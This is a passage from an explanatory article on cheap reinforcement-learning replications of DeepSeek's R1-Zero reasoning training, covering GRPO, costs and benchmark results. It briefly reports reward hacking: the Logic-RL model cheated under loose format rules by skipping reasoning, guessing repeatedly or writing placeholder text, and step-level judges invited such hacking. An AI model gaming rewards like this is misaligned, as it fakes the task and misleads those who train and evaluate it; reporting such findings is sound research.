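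The ratio ρᵢ compares an answer's current probability with its probability when the model wrote it. It matters because DeepSeek updated the model several times on each round of answers. In a later run on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and split them into 16 batches, with one update per batch. By the last batch, the model had changed 15 times since it wrote the answers, and the ratio accounts for those changes.

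Clipping keeps any one answer from moving the model too far. If ε is 0.2, a correct answer stops having an effect once it has become 20% more probable, and a wrong answer stops once it has become 20% less probable. Because the formula takes the smaller of the two terms, the limit applies only to movement in the intended direction, so a correct answer that has accidentally become less probable still gets the full correction.

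The last term, *Dᵢ*, estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when the current model and the reference copy give an answer the same probability and positive otherwise, and β sets its weight. In the 32-billion-parameter run, β was only 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. The model could therefore move far from its starting point over the whole run.

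GRPO is a variant of PPO, an older algorithm that usually trains a second model, the critic, to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. The critic is typically as large as the model itself, and predicting the reward is especially hard for long reasoning, since the model may later reverse what it wrote at the start. GRPO replaces the critic's prediction with the average score of a group of answers. DeepSeek compared the two algorithms on MATH with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did much worse than GRPO with a common default setting, but nearly as well once DeepSeek tuned that setting. GRPO therefore saved memory and tuning, but a team that could afford to tune PPO could probably have reached a similar result with it.

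### Why the base model has to be good already

Groups in which every answer fails make this kind of training very inefficient for a weak model. If each answer independently has a probability *p* of being correct, the chance that at least one of 16 is correct is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁶:

| Chance that one answer is correct | Chance of at least one correct answer in 16 | Such groups among 32 questions |
|---|---|---|
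| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.5 |
| 1% | 15% | 5 |
| 10% | 81% | 26 |

For the same amount of generated text, a model that succeeds 1% of the time gets less than a fifth as many useful groups as one that succeeds 10% of the time. A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time gets about one useful group every two steps. Real questions vary in difficulty, so a model with a low average may still do well on the easier ones and learn from those first.

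DeepSeek-V3-Base scored 15.6% on AIME before reinforcement learning, and AIME questions are harder than much of what a model needs to practise on. A developer with a weaker model can make training possible by choosing easier questions, as the Berkeley group did with its number game, but the model then learns to solve easier questions.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero reasoned well but was unpleasant to use. Its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained R1 in four stages:

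1. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of long, readable chains of thought. To make them, it sampled answers from R1-Zero, kept the correct ones, and had people and DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them in a more conversational style.
2. It applied reinforcement learning as it had for R1-Zero, with an extra reward for the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.
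3. It had the resulting model write several answers to many questions and kept about 600,000 correct, readable ones. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual answers and other general tasks, and fine-tuned the base model afresh on the whole set.
4. It ran a second stage of reinforcement learning, with rules to score reasoning and trained reward models to score helpfulness and harmlessness.

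The revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* allows a comparison of the two models:

| | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| Chinese high-school olympiad 2024 (CNMO) | 88.1% | 78.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 83.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests, judged against another model) | 24.7% | 87.6% |

The extra stages added only two points on AIME, and R1 did worse than R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad. The large gains were in programming and in everyday usefulness as a chatbot. A project testing whether reinforcement learning can produce long mathematical reasoning can therefore ignore most of the R1 pipeline, and has little reason to compare its cost with that of the finished R1.

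### What DeepSeek disclosed in January and what it added

The January report described the template, the two kinds of reward, the GRPO formula and the four stages of R1. It also covered the 32-billion-parameter run, DeepSeek's distilled models, and two approaches that had failed. Another group could learn from it what experiment to try, but it left out the number and sources of the training questions, the learning rate, the number of answers per question, the number of chips and the hours they ran. Anyone who attempted a replication that winter had to choose their own settings.

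In September 2025, Nature published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, with a supplement on the training. DeepSeek posted a revised preprint in January 2026. Together, the two versions supplied many of the missing settings, a breakdown of the data, the costs, and an account of the trials with smaller models. Reviewers had pressed for some of this. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, told Scientific American that the publication was "a very welcome precedent".

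The revision also gave better evidence that the scores did not come from memorised test questions. DeepSeek took its mathematical training questions for reinforcement learning only from competitions held before 2023. It tested R1 on AIME problems from 2025, which did not exist when DeepSeek trained the model. R1 solved 75% of them, compared with 80% for o1 and 22% for DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chatbot built on the same base model. Memorisation may have helped R1 on the 2024 problems, but it can't explain such a large lead over DeepSeek-V3 on the new ones.

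### The cost table

DeepSeek reports these costs, at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour:

| | R1-Zero | Creating the fine-tuning data | R1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 GPU-hours | 101,000 | 5,000 | 41,000 | 147,000 |
| Cost | $202,000 | $10,000 | $82,000 | $294,000 |

Training R1 took about 80 hours on the same 512 chips used for R1-Zero. The total includes R1-Zero because R1's first stage depended on examples from it. Someone who wanted just R1-Zero would need only the training in the first column, and someone who already had R1-Zero's weights could skip that training.

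The table leaves out salaries, the base model, the people who rewrote and checked examples, and every experiment that did not directly produce one of the two models.

At least one of those experiments was large. DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for more than 10,000 steps, with 512 answers a step, so the model generated about as many answers as R1-Zero did. The arithmetic per token was also similar, because R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has a mixture-of-experts design that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. If the answers were about as long, the Qwen run might have used a comparable amount of computing. DeepSeek doesn't give its GPU-hours, though, and the run could easily have used much less, since a smaller model is easier to run efficiently. Its cost would come on top of the $294,000.

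Preparing the rewards took work too, because answers are easy to mark only once there are reliable tests. Codeforces and AtCoder, another programming site, don't publish their full test cases, so DeepSeek had to build tests for 7,655 of their problems when it prepared data for R1. An older DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate the tests. DeepSeek then discarded tests that rejected known correct solutions and selected ones that exposed known wrong solutions.

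DeepSeek also had to write software that could run all this on a very large model. It split the work of generating answers across many chips, checked answers while other work continued, and moved idle models out of the chips' memory. Most of the small projects that followed avoided most of this difficulty by using free software and much smaller models.

### The attempts that failed

Before applying reinforcement learning to its largest model, DeepSeek tried it on a conventional model with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, the benchmark DeepSeek was using to decide what worked. As their answers grew longer, the models tended to repeat themselves rather than reason better.

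DeepSeek then moved to models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion parameters, and saw substantial gains. DeepSeek had gained the confidence to scale up from trials of a 30-billion-parameter model on A100 chips. That may be the 32-billion-parameter model with its size rounded, but the revised paper doesn't connect the two. DeepSeek concluded that researchers testing reinforcement learning from a base model should use a large one.

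DeepSeek also tried the two designs that many outsiders had favoured. It said step-level rewards failed because a single step is hard to define in general reasoning, and judging whether a step is right is harder still. Automatic labels were not good enough, and human labels would have been too slow to collect at scale. Using a trained model to judge steps also invited reward hacking, and retraining that model would have taken more computing. DeepSeek still found such models useful for choosing among finished answers, as OpenAI had with o1.

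For tree search, DeepSeek had the model mark its reasoning steps and used a second model, called a value model, to guide the search. It planned to train both models on the answers the search found and repeat the process. But the number of possible continuations is far larger for text than for chess. When DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each branch, the model could get stuck on mediocre solutions. The value model was also hard to train well, and because it guided every step, its errors harmed every later step.

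DeepSeek published no scores or computing costs for either attempt, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly it tried the methods. It cautions that its failures don't prove the methods can't work. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, reconstructed the path to R1 from DeepSeek's published account and found no dates for the two attempts beyond a reference to the "early stages" of the project. They drew both as side branches from the question of how to supervise reasoning. DeepSeek's revised paper also reports failures with 7- and 16-billion-parameter models, and there may be others that DeepSeek never mentioned.

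### A small model that did improve

The revised paper also contains a result that seems to contradict the failure of the small models. DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised in mathematics, for about 10,000 update steps and called the result Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero. It compared this model with Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version, which had learned to answer questions in the ordinary way:

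| | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero | 22.3% | 18.1% |

The 2025 column is more convincing because Alibaba released the base model in August 2024, after the 2024 exam but before the 2025 one. However, DeepSeek doesn't list the base model's score, so the 14-point difference on AIME 2024 is between two ways of training it further and does not directly measure what reinforcement learning added.

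The two reports can both be true. DeepSeek does not name the 7-billion-parameter model that failed, and it may have been a general model that solved competition problems too rarely to learn from them. A model specialised in mathematics would produce more correct answers in each group of 16. The earlier trials may also have been shorter or had poorer settings, since they came at the start of the project. DeepSeek also may not have regarded 22.3% as a meaningful success, because it was aiming to match o1. In any of these cases, a small model can learn from questions that are not too hard for it, and 7 billion parameters is not a fixed lower limit.

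If the January report had included the early failures, it might have discouraged groups that could only afford small models. DeepSeek advised using large models only after many of those groups had already published.

The paper is ambiguous about the date of the Qwen2-Math run, which bears on how much DeepSeek owed to o1. It says DeepSeek "conducted experiments on Qwen2-Math-7B (released August 2024) prior to the launch" of o1. Read literally, this puts the experiments in the few weeks between the model's release and 12 September 2024, so DeepSeek would have had a small version of the R1-Zero result before OpenAI announced o1. But the sentence goes on to explain that the aim was to use a base model that had not seen any reasoning model's output. For that purpose only the model's release date matters, and DeepSeek could have run the experiments at any time afterwards.

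The second reading seems more likely. The January report described the 32-billion-parameter run but not this one, even though a success that predated o1 would have been worth mentioning. The run also looks like a control added to answer the objection that recent base models learn to reason from other models' text on the web. The AIME 2025 scores can't settle the matter, since DeepSeek could have trained the model in 2024 and tested it again after the new exam came out.

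## January to April 2025: the first cheap runs from base models

Most university groups could afford to train only small models. Within days of DeepSeek's January report, groups in Berkeley and Hong Kong announced that models of 3 and 7 billion parameters had learned to check their own work. By the end of March, other researchers had found flaws in the GRPO formula, and two company-backed projects had matched DeepSeek's own result with a 32-billion-parameter model. The runs varied widely in size, and the largest were not cheap.

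### TinyZero and the $30 headline

Pan and colleagues released TinyZero on 24 January 2025. They had trained small Qwen2.5 models on two tasks, Countdown and multiplication. Their training script includes a critic, so by default it appears to use PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies.

The model with 0.5 billion parameters failed to learn to reason, but the one with 3 billion, which they ran on two GPUs, learned to search for solutions and verify them. According to their instructions, a model of up to 1.5 billion parameters fits on a single GPU, but the instructions don't cover how well a model that size learns. So the smallest model that can learn this way from Countdown has between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. At $2 per GPU-hour, $30 pays for 15 GPU-hours, or 7.5 hours on two GPUs.

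Pan's announcement made a limited claim: "We reproduced DeepSeek R1-Zero in the CountDown game, and it just works". The Independent's *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game* went further, reporting that the researchers claimed to have replicated R1, the finished chatbot, and describing this as recreating "an advanced AI model". It also mentioned DeepSeek's figure of less than $6 million, which was for pretraining, a step the Berkeley group had skipped. Further down, the article reported Pan's caution that testing the method on general reasoning would take far more computing power and cost much more than $30.

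### Competition mathematics with 8,000 problems

Countdown is a narrow test, since a model can get good at it without getting better at anything else. On 25 January Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), a group led from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, published a blog post on SimpleRL-Reason, which used real mathematics problems. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's base model for mathematics, and trained it on 8,000 problems from the MATH set. They used PPO, according to *How Difficulty-Aware Staged Reinforcement Learning Enhances LLMs' Reasoning Capabilities* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2025).

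The Hong Kong group said it had developed and run many of these experiments before DeepSeek released R1. It gave no dates, so outsiders can't check how much it had done by then. If the claim is right, at least one university group was already working on the simple recipe while others were building search trees and judges.

In March the same group published a much broader test, *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It applied GRPO to ten base models from several developers, with the same training settings and about 8,000 problems for each model. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. Some of the results were:

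| Base model | Average of six mathematics tests | AIME 2024, average of 32 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 12.1% → 20.9% | 0.3% → 0.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (Meta) | 10.6% → 22.0% | 0.2% → 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 11.3% → 29.2% | 0.0% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.3% → 55.2% | 0.3% → 15.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.2% → 59.5% | 8.6% → 24.0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.6% → 49.6% | 0.5% → 13.1% |
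| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.9% → 61.9% | 4.5% → 27.2% |

All ten models improved their average scores, though not all on the same tests. Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rose from 39.7% to 79.2%, but its AIME score did not change. Among the models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, only the Qwen models made real progress on AIME.

A score from a single test run can be misleading. The trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 40.0% of the AIME problems in one run but averaged 24.0% over 32 runs. Several small projects that winter reported scores from one answer per problem, so those scores have a wide margin of error.

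Zeng and colleagues also found that a training recipe that works for one base model can fail on another. They sorted the problems into sets by difficulty and trained Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on each set. On the hardest set, Mistral-7B almost never earned a reward. Its answers grew longer without improving, and the training collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B did best when trained on the same hard problems and worst when trained on the easiest ones. This is expected if a model learns only from questions that it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

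Rewards for formatting caused a similar problem. When the researchers subtracted a point from any answer outside a prescribed box, Llama-3.1-8B learned to use the box but did not learn to solve the problems. Many of its early correct answers were in the wrong format, so the penalty discouraged attempts that should have been reinforced. Even Qwen2.5-7B, which could follow the format from the start, got worse later in training.

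The group used GPT-4o to check the longer answers for habits such as verifying a result or backtracking. In Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking went from appearing in almost none of the answers to about half. In Qwen2.5-7B and 32B, these habits were common before training and changed little. Mistral-7B's longer answers were gibberish in a mixture of languages. Answer length, which many replications plotted as a sign of success, is therefore not reliable evidence of better reasoning.

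The study's best evidence that training added something new comes from Mistral-Small-24B. On AIME and another competition, the trained model stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of the base model with any number of attempts up to 128. If training had only made the model more reliable at problems it could already solve, the gap should have narrowed towards zero as attempts increased. Some of the gap may exist because base models often fail to stop writing or to state a final answer.

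### Logic puzzles

In February, *Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reported a run on puzzles that a program can generate in unlimited numbers. The puzzles are set on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and the solver must work out who is which. In one puzzle, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave, but his statement would then be true, which is impossible for a knave. So Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight.

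The researchers, mostly at Microsoft Research Asia and the investment firm Ubiquant, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for 3,600 steps on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven islanders. Its average score rose from 19% to 89%, compared with 81% for DeepSeek-R1 and 42% for o1. On puzzles with eight islanders, which it had not trained on, its score rose from 1% to 67%. Its scores on old AIME papers also rose by 125% in relative terms, a little more than doubling from a low base. That is more interesting than its beating o1 at the puzzles, which is not very surprising after thousands of steps of practice on them.

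Xie and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B rather than the base model. The two behaved almost identically during training, but the instruction-tuned one did slightly better on tests. This choice may explain why they reached the opposite conclusion about formatting, that strict rules are essential. Under looser rules, the model cheated by skipping the reasoning, guessing repeatedly, or writing "thinking process here" instead of reasoning. Base models often can't follow strict format rules at first, but an instruction-tuned model can, so it is rarely penalized for a good answer.

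Logic-RL also looked for an aha moment but found none. The frequency of words such as "check" and "verify" rose slowly and without jumps, and the model was already reflecting and exploring alternatives in some answers by step 10. In a comparison of three algorithms, PPO reached the highest accuracy but was much slower than REINFORCE++, a simpler method without a critic, and GRPO did worst. R1 had made GRPO famous, but TinyZero, SimpleRL-Reason and Logic-RL all got their results without it.

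### Matching DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter run

DeepSeek had applied R1-Zero's method to Qwen2.5-32B and reported 47% on AIME 2024. Anyone could download the same base model, so this result was a much fairer target than R1-Zero.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, reached 48.1%. They worked at the Chinese AI company StepFun and at Tsinghua University, and StepFun supplied the computing. They used PPO with 129,000 problems and a reward for correct answers only, and they dropped the term that keeps the model close to a reference copy. Their most important setting concerned the critic. PPO estimates the advantage of each token *t* as

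Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …, where δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Here rₜ is the reward at that token and V(sₜ) is the critic's prediction of the final reward from the text so far. If γ and λ are both 1, the estimate simplifies to Aₜ = r − V(sₜ), the actual final reward minus the prediction. With λ at 0.95, a common default, the estimate relies more on the critic's later predictions and less on the true outcome. Training became unstable at this setting, which fits DeepSeek's finding that PPO almost matched GRPO once tuned.

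Hu and colleagues emphasised that they had needed only a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps, but each of their steps used 16 times as many answers. DeepSeek's run used 512 answers a step, or about 5 million in all. Hu and colleagues generated 64 answers to each of 128 questions, or 8,192 a step. Over 1,200 steps, that makes about 9.8 million answers, nearly twice DeepSeek's total. Their run may still have been cheaper if its answers were shorter, but the step count alone does not show that it was.

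Trained with the same recipe, Open-Reasoner-Zero's models with 0.5, 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters scored 1.0%, 3.5%, 17.9% and 48.1% on AIME 2024. SimpleRL-Zoo had already brought the same 7-billion-parameter base model to 15.6% with about 8,000 problems. Open-Reasoner-Zero used 16 times as many and scored only 2.3 points higher at that size, but at 32 billion parameters it finished 21 points ahead. The two projects differed in more than their data, but the pattern suggests that the larger model had much more to gain from a bigger run. For the same reason, a small project can't learn much about large models from its own results.

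### What the base models could already do

A score after training means little without a fair score from before training to compare it with. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that this earlier score depends heavily on how the question is presented. The researchers, mostly from Singapore's universities and the company Sea, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the same five mathematics tests with different prompts. It averaged 0.0% with DeepSeek's template around each question, 26.5% with Alibaba's own template, and 38.2% with no template.

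They then trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version with each kind of prompt. Given suitable questions, it reached about 40% in every case, up from 33.1% without a template and 7.9% with DeepSeek's template. Two experimenters could therefore train the same model to the same level and report gains of about 7 and 32 points, though most of the larger gain would be recovery from an unfamiliar prompt.

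Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pretrained these models on questions joined to their answers, which would make them closer to instruction-tuned models than to base models. Whether that text included the test questions is a separate matter. In another run, they used Alibaba's template and trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model only on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Its accuracy on the harder tests nearly doubled. Those problems cannot have taught it competition mathematics, so the training must have drawn out ability it already had.

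Llama-3.2-3B, which Meta had not trained specifically for mathematics, gained very little from the same kind of reinforcement learning. It gained much more after Liu and colleagues pretrained it further on mathematical text.

They also ran R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 500 MATH questions. It already wrote things like "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", although DeepSeek had presented this behaviour as emerging from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning made this more common, but R1-Zero's answers with reflection were not necessarily more accurate. That comparison is hard to interpret, because a model may well reflect more on the questions it finds difficult.

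### Two divisions that distort GRPO

Liu and colleagues found that part of the growth in answer length came from the GRPO formula. Software applies GRPO token by token, and without the reference term the objective is

J = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ **(1/|oᵢ|)** Σₜ min( ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) ]

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) **/ std(r)**

where |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in answer *i* and ρᵢₜ is the probability ratio for its *t*-th token. The two parts in bold cause the trouble.

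Dividing by |oᵢ| spreads an answer's reward or penalty over its tokens. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.58, but one is 500 tokens long and the other 2,000. The penalty per token is 0.00116 for the short answer and only 0.00029 for the long one. The formula therefore favours longer answers when they are wrong and shorter answers when they are correct.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that are nearly always right or nearly always wrong. If 8 of 16 answers are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, so every advantage is multiplied by 2. If only 1 of 16 is correct, the standard deviation is 0.24, so every advantage is multiplied by about 4.1. The second question gets about twice the weight of the first, regardless of how useful it is.

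Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO (for "done right"), simply removes both:

J = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ Σₜ min( ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ) ]

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r)

In a test on Qwen2.5-1.5B, answers under ordinary GRPO kept getting longer after the reward had almost stopped rising. Dr. GRPO, a corrected version, largely prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter. This saved computation, but mathematical accuracy was similar to that of ordinary GRPO.

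The researchers found the same division by length in the PPO code of TRL, OpenRLHF and veRL, three widely used free packages, and in the code of SimpleRL and Open-Reasoner-Zero. PPO's published formula has no such term, so the programmers who implemented it had introduced the bias by accident. Many replication teams had taken growing answer length as a sign that they had reproduced R1-Zero, and after this finding they needed other evidence.

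Liu and colleagues used Dr. GRPO and the harder MATH questions to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 27 hours on eight A100 chips. With the same template before and after training, the model went from solving 5 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems (16.7%) to solving 13 (43.3%). They announced this score as a new record for a model of that size. With 30 problems and one answer to each, the standard error is about 9 points, so the record is less certain than the improvement.

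### DAPO's changes to clipping and sampling

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from TikTok's owner ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, made the most thorough fixes to the recipe. The team had a larger budget than the university groups, although it published neither its GPU-hours nor its costs. It too started from Qwen2.5-32B. Its first attempt with plain GRPO reached only 30% on AIME 2024, compared with DeepSeek's 47%, and the team suspected that DeepSeek's report had left out important details.

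Their revised objective is

J = E[ (1/Σᵢ|oᵢ|) Σᵢ Σₜ min( ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) Aᵢ ) ]

using only groups in which 0 < number of correct answers < G

with ε_low = 0.2 and ε_high = 0.28. Like Hu and colleagues, they dropped the reference term.

The two values of ε are meant to keep the model's answers varied. In the first attempt, the model soon began to write nearly identical answers to a question, so it stopped discovering better ones. This was partly because clipping limited the growth of unlikely tokens more than that of likely ones. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise to at most 1.2% before the formula stops rewarding the increase, while a token with a probability of 90% never reaches its limit of 108%. Raising the upper ε to 0.28 lets the rare token reach 1.28%. Over ten rounds at the limit, it would reach 11.8% instead of 6.2%. The researchers left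 the lower limit unchanged because loosening it would let the model drive the probability of rare tokens to zero.

The condition on the second line excludes groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, because they carry no signal. As the model improves, it gets every answer right on more questions, so each update uses less data. Yu and colleagues discarded such groups and sampled new questions until they had a full batch of useful ones. This meant generating more answers per step, but the model needed fewer steps, and total training time did not rise much.

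DAPO also replaces GRPO's average within each answer with an average over all the tokens in the group, so every token has equal weight. This removes the length bias Liu and colleagues found, though DAPO still divides by the standard deviation.

The remaining changes concern answers that reach the length limit. Plain GRPO treated an unfinished answer as wrong even if the reasoning was sound. The team first excluded such answers from the update, then added a gentler penalty that grows linearly from 0 at 16,384 tokens to −1 at 20,480.

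Adding the changes one after another gave these scores, each an average over 32 runs through the test:

| Version | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| + excluding unfinished answers | 36% |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38% |
| + gradual length penalty | 41% |
| + equal weight for every token | 42% |
| + discarding groups with no signal | 50% |

The last change appears to matter most, but its effect might have been smaller if the team had added it first. Yu and colleagues found that small differences in data or settings could produce large differences in results. A gain of one or two points from a single sequence of runs could easily be chance. The overall rise of 20 points is too large for that, and it shows how much a group could lose by following DeepSeek's published formula without the missing details.

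DAPO beat DeepSeek's score with half as many training steps. Each step used 512 answers, the same number as DeepSeek's, so DAPO trained on roughly 2.6 million answers, not counting those it discarded. Of the two projects that matched DeepSeek at this size, DAPO has a much stronger claim to greater efficiency.

The DAPO team also reported that its model hardly ever checked its reasoning early in training but did so regularly later. Zeng and colleagues had found such habits in the same base model from the start. Zeng's group has stronger evidence because it counted the habits throughout training, while the DAPO report gives only examples. However, the two groups used different prompts and may have defined these habits differently.

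### Free software and hobbyists

Small groups could download training software, whereas DeepSeek had to write its own. TinyZero and DAPO used ByteDance's veRL, and Open-Reasoner-Zero extended OpenRLHF. Hugging Face maintained TRL, a general package for training language models after pretraining. Unsloth, another free package, reduced the memory needed for training, which mattered most to people with a single GPU.

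Hugging Face also started Open-R1, a public attempt to rebuild DeepSeek's whole pipeline, including the reinforcement learning and the distilled models. Other projects aimed to make the method easy to understand. Ji and colleagues describe two of them. Simple-GRPO, from Fudan University in Shanghai, has a core of 300 lines of code. Datawhale-R1 is a Chinese tutorial that takes readers through a run on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

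Hardware needs could be modest even for training on images. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) describes a run that trained a 2-billion-parameter model on questions about images. The run took 1,500 steps on four H100 chips, with at most 700 tokens per answer.

Hobbyists documented their runs much less than the universities did. One person posted a copy of TinyZero's free code on GitHub with the description "Deepseek R1 zero tiny version own reproduce on two A100s". The page repeats the instructions from Pan and colleagues but lists no scores, hours or costs, so readers can't tell whether the model learned anything. People whose runs fail have less reason to write them up, so nobody knows how often a $30 attempt succeeds.

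### What the runs cost

Pan's price of under $30 covers one successful run, but not the failed model with 0.5 billion parameters, the comparison with an instruction-tuned model or any earlier trials. Liu and colleagues reported 27 hours on eight GPUs instead of a price. That is 216 GPU-hours, or $432 at the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek assumed for its newer H800s. The $432 excludes their experiments with templates and question sets, and running DeepSeek-V3-Base.

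Neither of the two 32-billion-parameter projects published its GPU-hours, so their costs can't be calculated. Hu and colleagues mention "frustrating failures" but don't say how many, and Yu and colleagues completed at least one run, the plain GRPO baseline, that fell well short of its target.

| Run | Starting model | Training problems | Result | Stated cost | Cost computed from GPU-hours | Failed runs counted? |
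|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | Qwen2.5-3B | Countdown puzzles | Learns to search and check | Under $30 | – | No |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | About 8,000 in mathematics | AIME 2024: 8.6% → 24.0% | – | – | – |
| Logic-RL | Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | Under 5,000 logic puzzles | Puzzles: 19% → 89% | – | – | – |
| Dr. GRPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Harder MATH questions | AIME 2024: 16.7% → 43.3%, one answer per problem | – | $432 (216 hours at $2) | No |
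| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-32B | 129,000 in mathematics and reasoning | AIME 2024: 48.1% after training | None | None | – |
| DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B | 17,000 in mathematics | AIME 2024: near 0% → 50% | None | None | – |

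## January 2025 onwards: cheap training that starts from a stronger model's reasoning

Many of the projects that reached high scores most cheaply in 2025 relied on a stronger model's reasoning instead of starting from a base model. Alongside R1, DeepSeek released six smaller, publicly downloadable models that had learned to reason by imitating R1's output. Projects that started from one of these needed reinforcement learning only to improve the model's existing reasoning. Others skipped reinforcement learning and trained a model to imitate a stronger one, sometimes with only a thousand examples.

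### Why imitation is cheaper

DeepSeek made the six models by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on the roughly 800,000 examples it had prepared for R1. To see whether reinforcement learning could have done the same job, it compared the 32-billion-parameter student with its reinforcement learning run on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the results:

| | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
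|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (pass@1) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| AIME 2024 (most common of 64 answers) | 60.0% | 83.3% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Open-Reasoner-Zero and DAPO later reached 48.1% and 50% on AIME from the same base model, so better settings for reinforcement learning closed little of the gap. With smaller models the gap was wider. In SimpleRL-Zoo, reinforcement learning brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 24.0% and left Llama-3.1-8B at 0.2%. DeepSeek's examples brought the same two models to 55.5% and 50.4%. (The SimpleRL-Zoo runs were much smaller than DeepSeek's, so the method is not the only difference.)

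Reinforcement learning leaves much of the chips' capacity idle because the model has to generate every answer one token at a time. In imitation, the solution already exists, so the chips can process all its tokens in parallel. The student also gets a target for every token, whereas in reinforcement learning an answer of several thousand tokens gets a single score. And the student can learn from solutions to problems it would never have solved on its own, which GRPO can't do because it gets no signal from those problems.

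By a rough calculation, training the student takes little compute. DeepSeek's examples average 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion in all, and DeepSeek trained on them two or three times. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a model with 32 billion parameters needs 1.7 to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. On H800 chips at 30% utilisation, that takes 1,500 to 2,300 GPU-hours, compared with 101,000 for R1-Zero's run, and costs about $3,100 to $4,600 at $2 an hour. A model with 1.5 billion parameters needs only about 70 to 110 GPU-hours.

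These figures exclude the teacher. About 600,000 of the examples came from an intermediate version of R1, which had finished its first stage of reinforcement learning and scored 74.0% on AIME 2024. The 32-billion-parameter student came within two points of that score with less than a twentieth of the teacher's parameters, though it trailed by more in science and programming. But imitation offers no obvious way to surpass the teacher. DeepSeek concluded that further advances might need stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. It added that reinforcement learning could also substantially improve its distilled models, and left that work to other researchers.

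### DeepScaleR

Within weeks, Luo, Tan and colleagues at Berkeley trained the smallest of the distilled models, with 1.5 billion parameters, using GRPO on about 40,000 problems (*DeepScaleR*, 2025). In their tests, the model scored 28.8% on AIME 2024 before this training.

The problems came from the 1984 to 2023 AIME papers, older AMC papers (the AMC is the easier competition that leads to AIME), and two collections of other competition problems. Where a data set had only written solutions, the researchers used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to extract the final answers. They then removed duplicates, checked for overlap with the test problems and dropped any problem that a program couldn't mark. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

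Their main change was to start with a low limit on the length of answers and raise it twice. Agentica's *DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview*, the description that the team published with the model, gives these stages:

| Longest answer allowed | Training steps | A100 chips | Answers per step | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
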